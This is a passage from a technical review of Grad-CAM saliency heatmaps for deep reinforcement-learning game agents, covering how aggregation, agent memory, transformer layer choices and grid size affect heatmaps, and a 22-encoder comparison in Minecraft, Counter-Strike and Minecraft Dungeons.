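A single heatmap per frame that covers every action makes it easier to compare encoders over many frames, and Schäfer and colleagues use an average of this kind in their comparison. The heatmap is meant to show what in the frame matters to any action the agent might take. The result depends heavily on the order of the steps used to compute it. In the example below, the first three rows are maps before the ReLU, and the last three are finished heatmaps scaled to a maximum of 1.

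| | Enemy | Tree | Inventory icon |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Turn left" | 6 | −2 | 0 |
| "Turn right" | −6 | 4 | 0 |
| "Drop item" | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Heatmap of the summed logits | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Average of the three heatmaps | 1 | 0.67 | 0.003 |
| Average of the three heatmaps, each rescaled first | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The enemy has the largest effect on both turning actions, but it disappears from the heatmap of the summed logits because +6 and −6 cancel. The gradient of the sum shows only what raises all the scores together. For an agent with a softmax, this is close to the worst possible target, since raising every logit equally has no effect on the agent's behaviour.

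Averaging the finished heatmaps keeps the enemy highlighted, because the ReLU removes the −6 before it can cancel anything. But if the software rescales each heatmap before averaging, the barely responsive "drop item" button counts as much as turning, and the inventory icon ends up as warm as the enemy. In the Minecraft agent, each of the ten outputs would supply a tenth of the average, however often the agent uses it. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati et al., 2022) describes a study of the game Pommerman that scaled the saliency changes for each action to between 0 and 1, as a compromise between showing their size and their direction.

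Leaving out the early rescaling only partly solves the problem. A button with a logit of −6 has a 0.25% chance of being pressed, and a small change in that logit moves the probability only about a hundredth as much as the same change at a logit of 0. An average of unscaled logit maps does not reflect this difference. Unscaled probability maps do, but the camera outputs have no probabilities and their units are arbitrary, so someone still has to decide how much weight to give camera movement. The camera outputs also need maps for both directions, or the average will omit everything that turns the camera left.

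An alternative is to show each action separately. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) colours each feature by the action it supports most. In an example with food around the agent, maps based on SARFA linked all the food west of the agent with moving west. Three other methods linked some of the food with moves that could not reach it. A single averaged map would have hidden this mistake.

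### What the agent remembers

A heatmap for the current frame does not show what an agent's LSTM has stored from earlier frames, whichever output the heatmap explains. Standard Grad-CAM follows the gradient back to the current frame's features and treats that stored state as fixed.

Suppose that x_t measures how strongly the encoder detects an enemy in frame t, and that the agent's attack logit is proportional to a memory m that follows the rule

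m_t = 0.9 m_{t−1} + 0.1 x_t

The current frame then accounts for only 10% of the logit's total sensitivity to enemies. The seven most recent frames together, about a third of a second at 20 frames per second, account for 52%. If the enemy steps behind a wall, the agent will keep attacking for a while, and the current heatmap cannot show why. The heatmap may still highlight something, such as the edge of the wall, because rescaling gives the warmest colour to whatever faint evidence remains.

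Following the gradient further back can produce a heatmap for each earlier frame. These heatmaps need a common scale, or a frame from two seconds ago will look as influential as the current one. DRLViz, a tool that Hickling and colleagues also describe, instead displays the stored vectors themselves, so that users can look for moments when the memory was similar.

Memory also affects how to compare encoders, because the same frame can produce different heatmaps after different histories. The stored record changes how the policy head responds to the new embedding. Feeding a single screenshot to two agents with empty memories tests them in a situation that occurs only at the start of a game. Playing the same recorded clip through both agents gives a fairer comparison.

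Many Atari agents have no LSTM and instead receive the last few frames stacked like the colour channels of one image. The first convolutional layer mixes these frames, so Grad-CAM produces one map for the whole stack, which people usually lay over the newest frame. A highlight beside the ball may therefore mark where the ball was a moment earlier. Rosynski and colleagues saw past positions of the ball and paddle in their Breakout maps and considered this an advantage because the maps gave some idea of how much the earlier frames mattered. However, the map cannot show which frame a highlight came from.

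A heatmap also leaves out inputs that aren't images. Vasco and colleagues' racing agent also receives 17 numbers, including its speed and recent steering angles, and these may explain an action better than anything in the image.

### Early Grad-CAM studies of reinforcement-learning agents

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and lists only seven that used gradient-based saliency, four of them with Grad-CAM. The list leaves out several of the studies described here, but the field has always been small. Its early studies mostly compared agents of different skill, which raises many of the same problems as comparing encoders.

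Luo and colleagues trained a simulated drone to collect cubes by moving left, forward or right. They compared a good policy, a barely trained one, and a faulty one that had learned never to go left, with the probability of the action taken as the Grad-CAM target. The good policy's heatmaps were brightest on the nearest cube and next brightest on the one behind it. The faulty policy's heatmaps highlighted the horizon and showed no response to a cube on the left. Their colours were also inverted relative to the good policy's, which the researchers called odd and did not explain.

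Inverted maps appear in other studies too. Rosynski and colleagues often got them from Grad-CAM, especially with less well-trained agents, and Weitkamp and colleagues show a Pong frame in which everything is lightly highlighted except the ball. The sign problem is one possible explanation. If channels that respond to objects have negative importance weights and channels that respond to the background have positive ones, the ReLU removes the objects and leaves the background.

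De la Cruz, Du and Taylor (2018), in *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the standard maps for their Atari agents impossible to interpret, so they moved the ReLU from the finished map to the importance weights:

L = Σ_k ReLU(α_k) A^k

This drops every channel with a negative weight, so no channel can lower a location's value. In the two-by-two example from the previous section, removing the water channel raises the top right cell from 0.25 to 0.5. The result is easier to read, but it overstates the importance of places where supporting and opposing features overlap.

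They used this version to study why pre-training helped their agents learn. They first trained a network to predict a non-expert's actions, using about 22,000 recorded frames of Pong and 10,000 of Breakout, and then used its weights to initialise the reinforcement learning agent. Total reward over training was 18% higher than the standard agent's in Pong and 8% higher in Breakout. For the heatmaps, they recorded a game played by the final agent and fed the same frames to a randomly initialised network, the pre-trained network and the final agent. The random network's maps covered most of the screen in Pong and concentrated on the bricks in Breakout. The pre-trained network's maps highlighted the paddles, and the final agent's followed the ball, with a weaker highlight on the paddles.

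The researchers suggest that the pre-trained network picked out the paddle because it is the object most closely tied to the player's actions. This also fits the causal confusion described earlier. With four stacked frames, the paddle's movement reveals the human's last action, which predicts the next one well whatever the ball is doing.

They also concluded that the final agent's focus on the paddles came from pre-training. The evidence for this is weaker, because they did not show maps for an agent trained without it, and those maps might have highlighted the paddles too. Each map also explained the action its own network would have chosen, so where the networks chose differently on the same frame, their maps differ partly because they explain different actions. Explaining the same action for all three networks would have removed this problem.

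Weitkamp and colleagues compared fully trained and partly trained agents on frames from games that one of the researchers had played, so that the frames would not favour either agent. They replaced the final ReLU with an ELU, which leaves positive values unchanged and compresses negative ones to between −1 and 0. In Pong, the partly trained agent's maps followed the ball. The fully trained agent won every game 21–0 by repeating one shot and seemed to react to the ball much less. Greydanus and colleagues had found something similar.

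In BeamRider, a shooting game, the fully trained agent wasted its three torpedoes at the start of each level. The researchers showed it 300 frames with the torpedoes unused, and it chose a torpedo-firing action on 219 of them. The heatmaps highlighted the torpedo icons even when it chose another action. The icons may have raised every logit, in which case the highlight would do little to explain the choice. A heatmap of the difference between the logits for "fire torpedo" and the chosen action would have helped to settle this.

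In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent never learned to surface for air, and the heatmaps from before its death did not highlight the oxygen bar. Weitkamp and colleagues suggest that the agent had never connected the bar with dying. This is hard to judge from their heatmaps, which explain the actions the agent took, because low oxygen should mainly affect the logit for "up". Rosynski and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps also missed the oxygen bar, even though their best Seaquest agent scored 9,521 points, compared with 1,749 for Weitkamp and colleagues' agent. A heatmap that doesn't highlight the oxygen bar is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignores it.

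Joo and Kim (2019), in *Visualization of deep reinforcement learning using Grad-CAM*, applied the method to well-trained agents in several Atari games. Hickling and colleagues report that the maps generally highlighted the more important parts of the screen. In a follow-up, *Determining the Possibility of Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Grad-CAM* (2020), Joo and Kim gave an agent trained on DemonAttack 1,000 images from each of four other games. They scored how closely its heatmaps matched the objects on the screen, and the scores ranged from 0.62 for Phoenix to 0.17 for Seaquest. When they kept the convolutional layers and retrained the rest of the network on each game, the games with higher scores benefited more, though four games are too few to establish the pattern. Here the heatmaps served to test whether the encoder could detect unfamiliar objects rather than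 to explain the agent's choices, since an action chosen for DemonAttack means little in Pong.

More recent work has tried to make such comparisons more systematic. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies what agents' saliency maps highlight, using layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backward through the network one layer at a time to divide an output among the inputs. The paper repeats its key results with two gradient methods and a perturbation method, a precaution most early Grad-CAM studies did not take.

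Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, address the lack of a known right answer to check an explanation against. They rebuilt the Atari console as a program that gradients can pass through, and it exactly reproduces the memory and screen of all 64 supported games. Researchers can use it to test whether a gradient method correctly traces a pixel back to the joystick or to a byte of memory. But the program doesn't provide a known right answer for how an agent chooses its actions, so it cannot show which heatmap of the agent is right.

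## Applying Grad-CAM to convolutional, transformer and other encoders

Grad-CAM computes gradients from a chosen target back to a chosen target layer. Choosing the layer is almost automatic in a convolutional encoder, but producing a heatmap from a vision transformer takes several more decisions, which Grad-CAM's formulas don't settle. Schäfer and colleagues used both kinds of encoder and two less common designs, so their study covers most of the decisions involved in comparing encoders. They drew all their heatmaps with pytorch-grad-cam, a widely used open-source library.

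### Encoders with a built-in grid

The simplest case is a ResNet, a convolutional network whose blocks each add their result to their input. Its activations form a stack of grids, so pytorch_grad_cam's *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models* applies Grad-CAM to it without reshaping them. Schäfer and colleagues used the last ResNet block as the target layer. The library's guide, reproduced in Gitpedia's *Pytorch grad cam*, recommends the same layer for two standard ResNets. According to the guide, users who are unsure which layer to choose can name several, and the software averages their maps.

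FocalNet, which was trained to classify photographs, also keeps a grid. Each block uses focal modulation, which gathers context from progressively larger neighbourhoods around a location and uses it to adjust that location's features. The network averages all locations at the end, so every cell of its last grid contributes to the embedding. Schäfer and colleagues used the layer normalisation before the last focal modulation as the target layer. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales the numbers at each location to a standard mean and spread. The heatmap therefore shows the features before the last focal modulation adjusts them.

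The Stable Diffusion encoder is the first half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress an image and then reconstruct it. It turns a 256-by-256-pixel image into a 32-by-32 grid with four channels. The target layer was the last ResNet block in the encoder's middle section, where the grid is already 32 by 32. An attention layer normally comes just before that block, so the features Grad-CAM uses already combine information from distant parts of the image.

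The Stable Diffusion encoder and the Impala ResNet, a small convolutional network common in game-playing agents, both pass flattened grids to the policy head. The embedding sizes confirm this, at 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 for Stable Diffusion and 15 × 15 × 32 = 7,200 for Impala. The policy head can therefore treat each location differently, so averaging gradients across locations can hide what matters.

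Flattening has other drawbacks. *Impoola* (2025) reports that in an Impala network for 64-pixel images, 83.76% of the 626,256 weights belong to the layer that receives the flattened grid. It suggests that this makes training unstable and proposes average pooling instead. Schäfer and colleagues also suspect that Impala's large embeddings explain why its training loss varied so much between seeds in Counter-Strike. Pooling would also make the heatmaps easier to interpret, but the agent would lose the separate values for each location that help it aim.

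### Turning patch tokens into a grid

A vision transformer has no channels in the convolutional sense, so applying Grad-CAM to one requires choosing a substitute. The small DINOv2 encoder, for example, turns a 224×224-pixel image into 256 patch tokens and a class token, each with 384 numbers.

1. Pick a layer. Its activations form a table with 257 rows, one per token, and 384 columns.
2. Drop the class token's row, because it belongs to no place in the image.
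3. Arrange the other 256 rows, which are in reading order, into a grid of 16 by 16.
4. Treat each of the 384 columns as a channel.
5. Average the gradients in each column over the 256 patch tokens to get the channel's importance weight.

The remaining steps are the same as for a convolutional encoder, but the activations differ. In a standard ResNet, a channel's activations are zero or positive, and a high value means some pattern is present. A transformer's activations can be negative, and a single channel need not have a meaning on its own. A negative activation multiplied by a negative weight adds to the weighted sum, so a location can look important because it lacks a feature. The sums can also be negative almost everywhere, and the ReLU then sets most of the map to zero. At least one benchmark takes absolute values because its transformer maps were otherwise empty.

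Step 5 has an alternative. Instead of averaging over the patch tokens, some software takes the weights from the class token's gradient alone:

α_k = ∂y/∂F_class,k

Here F_class,k is the k-th number in the class token. The weights give the direction in which the class token would have to change to raise the output. The heatmap highlights the patches whose features point in that direction, which may not be the patches that contributed most to the output.

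### Why maps from the last layer go blank

The end of the network is the natural place to apply Grad-CAM in a convolutional encoder, but it gives a blank map in a transformer that outputs only its class token. Each transformer block first lets the tokens exchange information through attention, then updates each token separately with a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). After the last block, the encoder passes on the class token and discards the patch tokens. Changing a patch token at that point cannot affect the action, so its gradient is exactly zero, which makes the importance weights and the map zero too.

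When a transformer's output is read from the class token, changing a patch token can affect the output only up to the last attention step, where the class token last collects information from the patches. The library therefore recommends the normalisation layer right before that step, and Schäfer and colleagues used it for all their vision transformers. This limit does not apply to an agent whose policy head receives the patch tokens themselves, as NitroGen's appears to with its 256 vectors per frame.

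The class-token weights from the previous section avoid the blank map but produce a misleading one. The class token's gradient is not zero after the last block, so these weights still give a heatmap there. However, that heatmap ranks patch tokens that no longer affect the output.

pytorch_grad_cam is not fully consistent about which layer it uses. For one large vision transformer, its recipe uses the output of the second-to-last block instead of the normalisation layer that follows it. That layer only rescales the features, but this can change the map. Suppose one token has features (10, −10) and another has (1, −1). With the same importance weights, the first scores ten times as high as the second. After layer normalisation, both are (1, −1) and score the same.

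Using the normalisation layer also has a weakness, because averaging the gradients discards differences in how much information the class token receives from each patch. Suppose it receives 50% of its new information from patch 1, 10% from patch 2 and almost none from patch 3. One feature has the values 4, 1 and 4 in these patches, and the output is the amount of this feature that the class token receives. If the attention weights stay fixed, the patches contribute 2, 0.1 and about 0. Grad-CAM averages the gradients 0.5, 0.1 and 0 to get 0.2, then multiplies the feature values by this average, which gives scores of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. The heatmap therefore shows patch 3 as warm as patch 1, although patch 3 contributes almost nothing to the output.

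### How grid size changes the picture

The table gives the size of the heatmap before enlargement for the encoders in Schäfer and colleagues' study whose grid size can be worked out from the published sizes or the network's standard design. The software first squeezes the 640 by 360 Minecraft screen into a square image, so the last column shows how much of the original screen one cell covers.

| Encoder | Input (pixels) | Grid | Cells | Screen area per cell (pixels) |
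|---|---|---|---|---|
| FocalNet, all sizes | 224 | 7 × 7 | 49 | 91 × 51 |
| CLIP ResNet50 | 224 | 7 × 7 | 49 | 91 × 51 |
| Custom vision transformer, 16-pixel patches | 128 | 8 × 8 | 64 | 80 × 45 |
| ViT Tiny, 16-pixel patches | 224 | 14 × 14 | 196 | 46 × 26 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 224 | 14 × 14 | 196 | 46 × 26 |
| Impala ResNet | 128 | 15 × 15 | 225 | 43 × 24 |
| Custom vision transformer, 16-pixel patches | 256 | 16 × 16 | 256 | 40 × 23 |
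| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 224 | 16 × 16 | 256 | 40 × 23 |
| DINOv2, all sizes | 224 | 16 × 16 | 256 | 40 × 23 |
| Stable Diffusion encoder | 256 | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 20 × 11 |

(CLIP is a family of encoders that learned by matching images with captions.)

These differences alone can make one encoder look more focused than another. Suppose FocalNet, DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion all respond only to one small enemy, so each map has one cell at 1 and the rest at 0. After bilinear enlargement, the part of the heatmap above half its maximum covers about 0.61 of a cell. On the Minecraft screen, that is roughly 2,900 pixels for FocalNet, 550 for DINOv2 and 140 for Stable Diffusion. The Stable Diffusion map looks 21 times as precise as the FocalNet map, although all three encoders did equally well.

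The two custom vision transformers, for example, have the same patch size and number of layers, but the 256-pixel version has four times as many cells as the 128-pixel version. Its heatmaps can therefore show smaller spots even if both encoders rely on the same objects. A viewer could easily conclude from the smaller spots that the larger input had taught the agent to concentrate on details.

A simple precaution is to average the finer maps down to the coarsest grid before comparing them. The 16 by 16 maps become 8 by 8 when each block of four cells is merged into one. This removes their advantage in sharpness, but it also removes real detail, so a small enemy may disappear into its surroundings. Averaging also can't restore detail lost when the frame was shrunk before reaching the encoder.

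### When a token no longer stands for its place

Interpreting a transformer's heatmap also requires assuming that each patch token still represents its own square of the image, and every round of attention weakens this assumption. Schäfer and colleagues' custom vision transformers have four layers, so three rounds of attention come before the target layer. There are eleven rounds in the twelve-layer ViT Tiny and 23 in the large DINOv2 encoder, assuming it has the usual 24 layers. Each block adds its result to the existing token, which helps the token keep some information about its own square, but the same highlight is still weaker evidence about a location in the large DINOv2 encoder than in a four-layer network.

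Eriksson and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied Grad-CAM to ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer with 16-pixel patches. They fine-tuned it to recognise 101 kinds of food and used the output of a late attention step as the target layer. Most of the maps had no apparent relation to the picture. They found the few good maps by choosing, for each image, an attention block that gave a coherent result. They attribute the failures mainly to the weak link between a token and its place in the image, and to enlarging late-layer activations as if that link were intact.

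Their result does not show that every transformer recipe fails, since they did not use the normalisation layer that the library recommends. They also judged the maps by eye, and a network may rely on parts of the picture that a person would not expect. But they found their good examples by picking the best-looking block for each image. A researcher who does this can find good-looking maps for almost any paper, and readers will not see the maps that looked like noise.

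Eriksson and colleagues got clearer maps from gradient-weighted attention rollout. This method multiplies the attention weights of successive layers together to trace information back to the original squares, and uses gradients to emphasise the attention that supports a chosen output. For dishes that contained both rice and noodles, it highlighted the right ingredient for each label. The gradients seem to matter, since plain rollout could not separate different targets in an example from Cheng (2025). Grad-CAM failed to highlight the targets at all in the same example. A method that gives the same map for every target could not show why an agent jumped instead of attacking.

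### Artefact tokens in DINOv2

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports a more specific problem in some large vision transformers, where about 2% of the patch tokens had a norm (the size of the vector) roughly ten times that of the others. These tokens usually appeared in uninformative parts of the image, such as plain background. They held less information than ordinary tokens about their own position and pixels, but more about the image as a whole. The researchers concluded that the network was reusing redundant patches to store global information.

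To fix this, they trained the network with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The global information then moved to the registers, and the odd patch tokens disappeared. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the large norms in DINOv2 and CLIP to a small set of neurons. They got much the same benefit without retraining by shifting those neurons' activity to an extra, untrained token.

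In a game frame, a bright square in an empty sky may therefore mark where the network stores a summary of the scene. The target layer affects how visible the square is. At the output of a block, a token ten times larger than the rest can dominate the weighted sum. If it sets the heatmap's maximum, a tree with a tenth of its score gets a value of 0.1 and nearly vanishes. The normalisation layer brings all tokens to a similar size, so Schäfer and colleagues' choice of layer should largely prevent one token from dominating in this way. Normalisation doesn't restore the missing local information, though, and the square can still light up if its summary contains features that support the action.

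The problem could also bias a comparison between encoders. When Darcet and colleagues tested six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had artefact tokens. The smallest of those three is the size that Schäfer and colleagues call ViT-L/14, which was the frozen encoder with the best results in Minecraft. If its heatmaps showed more isolated spots in the background than those of a small transformer trained end to end, the cause might be artefact tokens and not a difference in what the two agents had learned about trees.

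### Over a hundred maps from one network

*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of these choices. It lists six places in a transformer block where Grad-CAM could take its features. The table shows them in the order the network computes them. The last column follows from the blank-map argument above, for a network that outputs only its class token.

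| Where the features come from | What they are | Patch-token gradients in the last block |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised tokens before attention | Each token, rescaled | Generally not zero |
| Attention weights | How much each token draws on each other token | Zero |
| Output of each attention head | Each token's newly collected information | Zero |
| Normalised tokens before the MLP | Each token after the exchange, rescaled | Zero |
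| MLP output | The update to each token | Zero |
| Block output | The finished token | Zero |

(An attention head is one of several attention operations that a block runs in parallel. For the attention weights, the last column refers to those that determine how patch tokens are updated, since the class token's own attention weights still affect the output.)

For each place, one can take the importance weights from the patch tokens or from the class token. With several heads, one can also add their values before or after the ReLU. If two heads give a location +3 and −2, adding before the ReLU gives 1 and adding after it gives 3.

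Wall and colleagues drew the maps for one photograph of a terrier, using ViT-B/16. Six places in each of the model's twelve blocks and two kinds of weights give 144 maps, and the class token's raw attention adds twelve more. Some maps highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and others looked almost inverted. Middle layers often gave more plausible maps than the last layer, where maps based on patch-token gradients were nearly blank. One photograph can't show which recipe is best, and the researchers don't claim that it does, but the results show that "Grad-CAM on a vision transformer" can refer to many different maps.

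They then checked how well published papers deal with this. In April 2026 they searched for papers from 2021 onwards that mentioned both Grad-CAM and vision transformers, and kept those available from two large open archives of conference papers or from the journal IEEE Access. This left about 550 candidates, of which 175 actually applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a transformer. Wall and colleagues sorted them by how they supported the adaptation:

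| Support for the adaptation | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Justified it, or cited earlier work on transformers as the basis | 26 | 15% |
| Cited such work without saying that they followed it | 18 | 10% |
| Cited only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| Cited only the pytorch-grad-cam library | 17 | 10% |
| Cited nothing on Grad-CAM | 13 | 7% |

The 26 papers in the first row also used different methods. Thirteen introduced or fully specified their own, and the other thirteen adopted one of these. Eight of the adopters used the method from ALBEF, a model that matches images with text. One of the method's two versions relies on attention between words and image patches, so it cannot be used on an encoder that receives only game frames.

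The methods fall into two broad groups. Some keep Grad-CAM's structure and treat the numbers in each token as channels, as Schäfer and colleagues did. Others multiply each attention weight by its own gradient. Bousselham (2025), in *LeGrad*, gives a reason for using gradients of attention. If A is the table of attention weights and δ a small change to it, the score s changes by approximately the sum of each gradient times its change:

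s(A + δ) ≈ s(A) + Σ (∂s/∂A) δ

A positive gradient therefore means that slightly more attention to a patch would raise the score. A map made from these gradients reflects the flow of information between tokens rather than the contents of the patch, so it should not be compared directly with a map made from token features.

The audit measures how papers justify and report their maps, not whether the maps are wrong. A paper that cites only the library may still be easy to reproduce if it names the layer and keeps the default settings. Wall and colleagues also acknowledge that the sample comes from a few venues. However, 135 of the 175 papers used Grad-CAM only to produce pictures, and when a paper doesn't state how it made a picture, readers have little way to tell whether the picture is typical or the best of many attempts.

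### Whether a fixed recipe is enough

Wall and colleagues ask researchers who apply Grad-CAM to transformers to report where the features come from, which output they explain, what happens to the class token, how the tokens become a grid, and how everything is averaged. They do not recommend abandoning the method. Their advice suggests a defence of heatmap comparisons. Even if no recipe is uniquely correct, a researcher can choose one in advance, describe it fully and apply it to every encoder. Nobody can then select flattering maps, and any differences should come from the encoders.

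Schäfer and colleagues meet much of this standard. They name the library, give a target layer for each architecture and explain that they averaged the maps over all actions. Readers have to find the remaining details, such as how the gradients are averaged and the maps rescaled, in the library's code.

The defence is strongest where the networks are most alike, as with two agents that share a frozen encoder. The large CLIP and DINOv2 encoders are also similar enough, since both take 224-pixel images, cut them into 14-pixel patches, have 24 layers and output a class token, so the recipe works the same way on both. A consistent difference between their maps would probably reflect how the encoders were trained or how their policy heads use them, although artefact tokens could still interfere.

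Grad-CAM comparisons work much less well across architectures, because the same procedure no longer measures the same thing. In a ResNet that ends in average pooling, the encoder only averages the features after the target layer, whereas a vision transformer still applies an attention step and an MLP. One study that Wall and colleagues review compared averaging CLIP's patch tokens with using its class token as the output for Grad-CAM. Averaging gave more complete maps of the objects, while the class token gave sharper ones. The image and target layer were the same, so the difference came only from the last step, even though it might look like a difference in focus. FocalNet averages its locations and DINOv2 uses a class token, so a comparison between them also includes this effect.

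Using a recipe consistently doesn't make it a good one. A researcher could apply the last-block, class-token version to every transformer, report it perfectly, and obtain maps of patch tokens that have no effect on any action. Even a sensible recipe may give a result that depends on one arbitrary choice. For example, CLIP might highlight the sky and DINOv2 the tree when the features come from the normalisation layer, while both highlight the tree when the features come from the block output just before it. The difference between the encoders' maps would then be due to the normalisation as much as to the encoders.

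A better test would use at least two reasonable recipes for each architecture, reduce all the maps to a common grid, and check whether the maps differ more between encoders than between recipes. This takes little extra work because the agents do not have to be retrained. Schäfer and colleagues used one recipe per architecture, so their heatmaps are better suited to comparing similar encoders than to comparing a ResNet with a transformer.

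## The comparison of 22 encoders in Minecraft, Counter-Strike and Minecraft Dungeons

Schäfer and colleagues studied which visual encoders keep the information an agent needs when it learns from only minutes or hours of human play. Most of their evidence is scores. The heatmaps take up one short section and an appendix, and are meant to show what the encoders have learned. The study first appeared in December 2023. By June 2025 the researchers had added most of the Counter-Strike results, the Counter-Strike heatmaps and a warning against reading too much into any of the heatmaps.

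### Three games and one policy head

Twelve of the 22 encoders are end-to-end encoders, based on six designs: the Impala ResNet, two custom ResNets for 128-pixel and 256-pixel images, the vision transformer ViT Tiny, and two custom vision transformers for the same image sizes. The researchers trained each design with and without image augmentation, which makes small random changes to the training images. They varied the colours, brightness and contrast, rotated images by up to 2 degrees and shifted them by up to 2 pixels.

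The other ten encoders are frozen: three versions each of CLIP, DINOv2 and FocalNet, plus the Stable Diffusion encoder. None has an augmented version. The researchers computed the embedding of every training frame once, stored it, and trained the policy head on the stored embeddings. For the largest DINOv2 encoder, this cut the time for 2,500 training steps from 280 minutes to under five. Random augmentation would have lost this time saving, because each altered image needs a new embedding.

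All the agents use the same policy head design, which includes the LSTM described earlier. The LSTM learned from random sequences of 100 consecutive frames and started each sequence with an empty memory. The researchers trained every agent with three seeds.

| | Minecraft | Counter-Strike | Minecraft Dungeons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Chop a tree within a minute | Turn on the spot and shoot approaching enemies | Fight and navigate through one level |
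| View | First person | First person | From above at an angle, centred on the character |
| Human play | 40 minutes | 45 minutes from one expert | Over 8 hours from four players |
| Outputs | 2 camera values, 8 buttons | 2 camera values, 1 button | 4 joystick values, 11 on/off controls |
| Test of each trained agent | 100 attempts | Three sessions of five minutes | 20 runs of up to five minutes |

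### How well the agents played

The next two tables give each encoder's mean over the three seeds, plus or minus one standard deviation. The Minecraft figures are the percentage of attempts in which the agent chopped a tree, and the Counter-Strike figures are kills per minute.

| End-to-end encoder | Minecraft | Minecraft, augmented | Counter-Strike | Counter-Strike, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
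| Impala ResNet | 4.00 ± 4.00 (two seeds) | 14.00 (one seed) | 6.78 ± 7.06 | 11.73 ± 8.42 |
| ResNet 128 | 12.67 ± 3.86 | 10.00 ± 1.41 | 0.38 ± 0.29 | 17.40 ± 2.08 |
| ResNet 256 | 10.00 ± 2.45 | 6.67 ± 1.70 | 1.18 ± 1.27 | 11.40 ± 4.93 |
| ViT Tiny | 23.33 ± 4.19 | 20.00 ± 5.66 | 0.09 ± 0.14 | 6.67 ± 2.25 |
| Custom ViT 128 | 19.00 ± 2.94 | 20.33 ± 8.06 | 2.56 ± 2.08 | 7.29 ± 1.32 |
| Custom ViT 256 | 24.33 ± 0.94 | 13.67 ± 2.62 | 0.24 ± 0.62 | 5.36 ± 1.74 |

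| Frozen encoder | Counter-Strike | Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet50 | 5.56 ± 0.84 | 19.33 ± 8.65 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 6.02 ± 1.01 | 11.33 ± 1.25 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2.87 ± 1.85 | 11.33 ± 3.30 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | 3.53 ± 1.68 | 22.33 ± 2.49 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 2.98 ± 1.92 | 25.33 ± 2.05 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 5.45 ± 1.34 | 32.00 ± 1.63 |
| FocalNet Large | 1.93 ± 1.33 | 16.00 ± 5.66 |
| FocalNet XLarge | 2.44 ± 0.58 | 15.33 ± 4.03 |
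| FocalNet Huge | 1.36 ± 0.87 | 13.00 ± 1.41 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.87 ± 0.49 | 20.00 ± 5.89 |

In Minecraft, the largest DINOv2 encoder did best, succeeding in 32% of attempts. The best end-to-end encoder, the custom ViT 256 without augmentation, succeeded in 24.33%. Each run consisted of 100 attempts, so the published means and spreads fit only one set of results: 30, 32 and 34 successes in the three DINOv2 runs, and 23, 25 and 25 in the three ViT 256 runs. The difference is statistically significant, so it is probably real. The researchers also tested OpenAI's VPT agents, which had learned from far more recorded Minecraft play. The largest VPT models succeeded in 25% and 33% of attempts, about as often as the DINOv2 agent, but smaller ones reached 48% to 55%.

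By the same arithmetic, the three CLIP ResNet50 runs must have succeeded 8, 21 and 29 times out of 100. All three agents shared one frozen encoder, so the difference between 8% and 29% came from differences in their trained policy heads. That difference is nearly as large as the one between the worst and best encoders in the study. A heatmap from one of these agents would therefore reflect the particular training run as much as the encoder.

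In Counter-Strike, the augmented ResNet 128 did best with 17.40 kills a minute, slightly more than the 14.32 of a person who doesn't play games and about half the 33.21 of a strong player. The best frozen encoder, CLIP ViT-B/16, made 6.02, though it tied for last among the frozen encoders in Minecraft. The end-to-end encoders also ranked differently in the two games. The ViT 256 without augmentation was the best of them in Minecraft but made only 0.24 kills a minute in Counter-Strike, while the augmented ResNet 128 chopped a tree in just 10% of its Minecraft attempts.

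For Minecraft Dungeons, the researchers plotted the share of runs that reached each of six zones in the level. The mid-sized DINOv2 ViT-B/14 got further than every other encoder, including the end-to-end ones. The Stable Diffusion encoder did notably worse than all three DINOv2 encoders but better than FocalNet and CLIP. Augmentation helped almost all the end-to-end encoders, and the ResNets did slightly better than the vision transformers. Using 128-pixel images instead of 256-pixel ones did not hurt performance.

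The agents' speed may have affected this ranking. The software could slow down Minecraft and Counter-Strike to wait for the agent, but not Minecraft Dungeons. The researchers aimed for ten actions per second. The agent with DINOv2 ViT-B/14 reached 9.81, the one with the larger ViT-L/14 reached 7.93, and the one with FocalNet XLarge reached only 6.13. Schäfer and colleagues saw no behaviour suggesting that this held the slower agents back much. If it did, a heatmap could not show it, because a slow agent may pick out the right enemy and still react too late.

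Another experiment suggests that the encoder is sometimes not the main limit on performance. The researchers retrained four of the best Minecraft agents on a tenth of the data, about three and a half minutes of play. The success rate fell from 32% to 15% with the largest DINOv2 encoder and from 24.33% to 10.33% with the custom ViT 256. The researchers had expected a smaller drop with frozen encoders, since these did not have to be trained on so few images. Because performance fell similarly whether or not the encoder was frozen, they suggest that the policy head was the bottleneck.

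### What the gap in Counter-Strike compares

In Counter-Strike, only the best end-to-end encoders beat all the frozen encoders. Schäfer and colleagues conclude more broadly that all the frozen encoders performed worse than end-to-end encoders, but three frozen encoders beat the augmented ViT 256, and the best frozen encoder beat five of the six end-to-end encoders trained without augmentation. The sixth, the Impala ResNet, averaged 6.78 kills a minute with a standard deviation of 7.06, so its lead over the best frozen encoder is little evidence that it is better.

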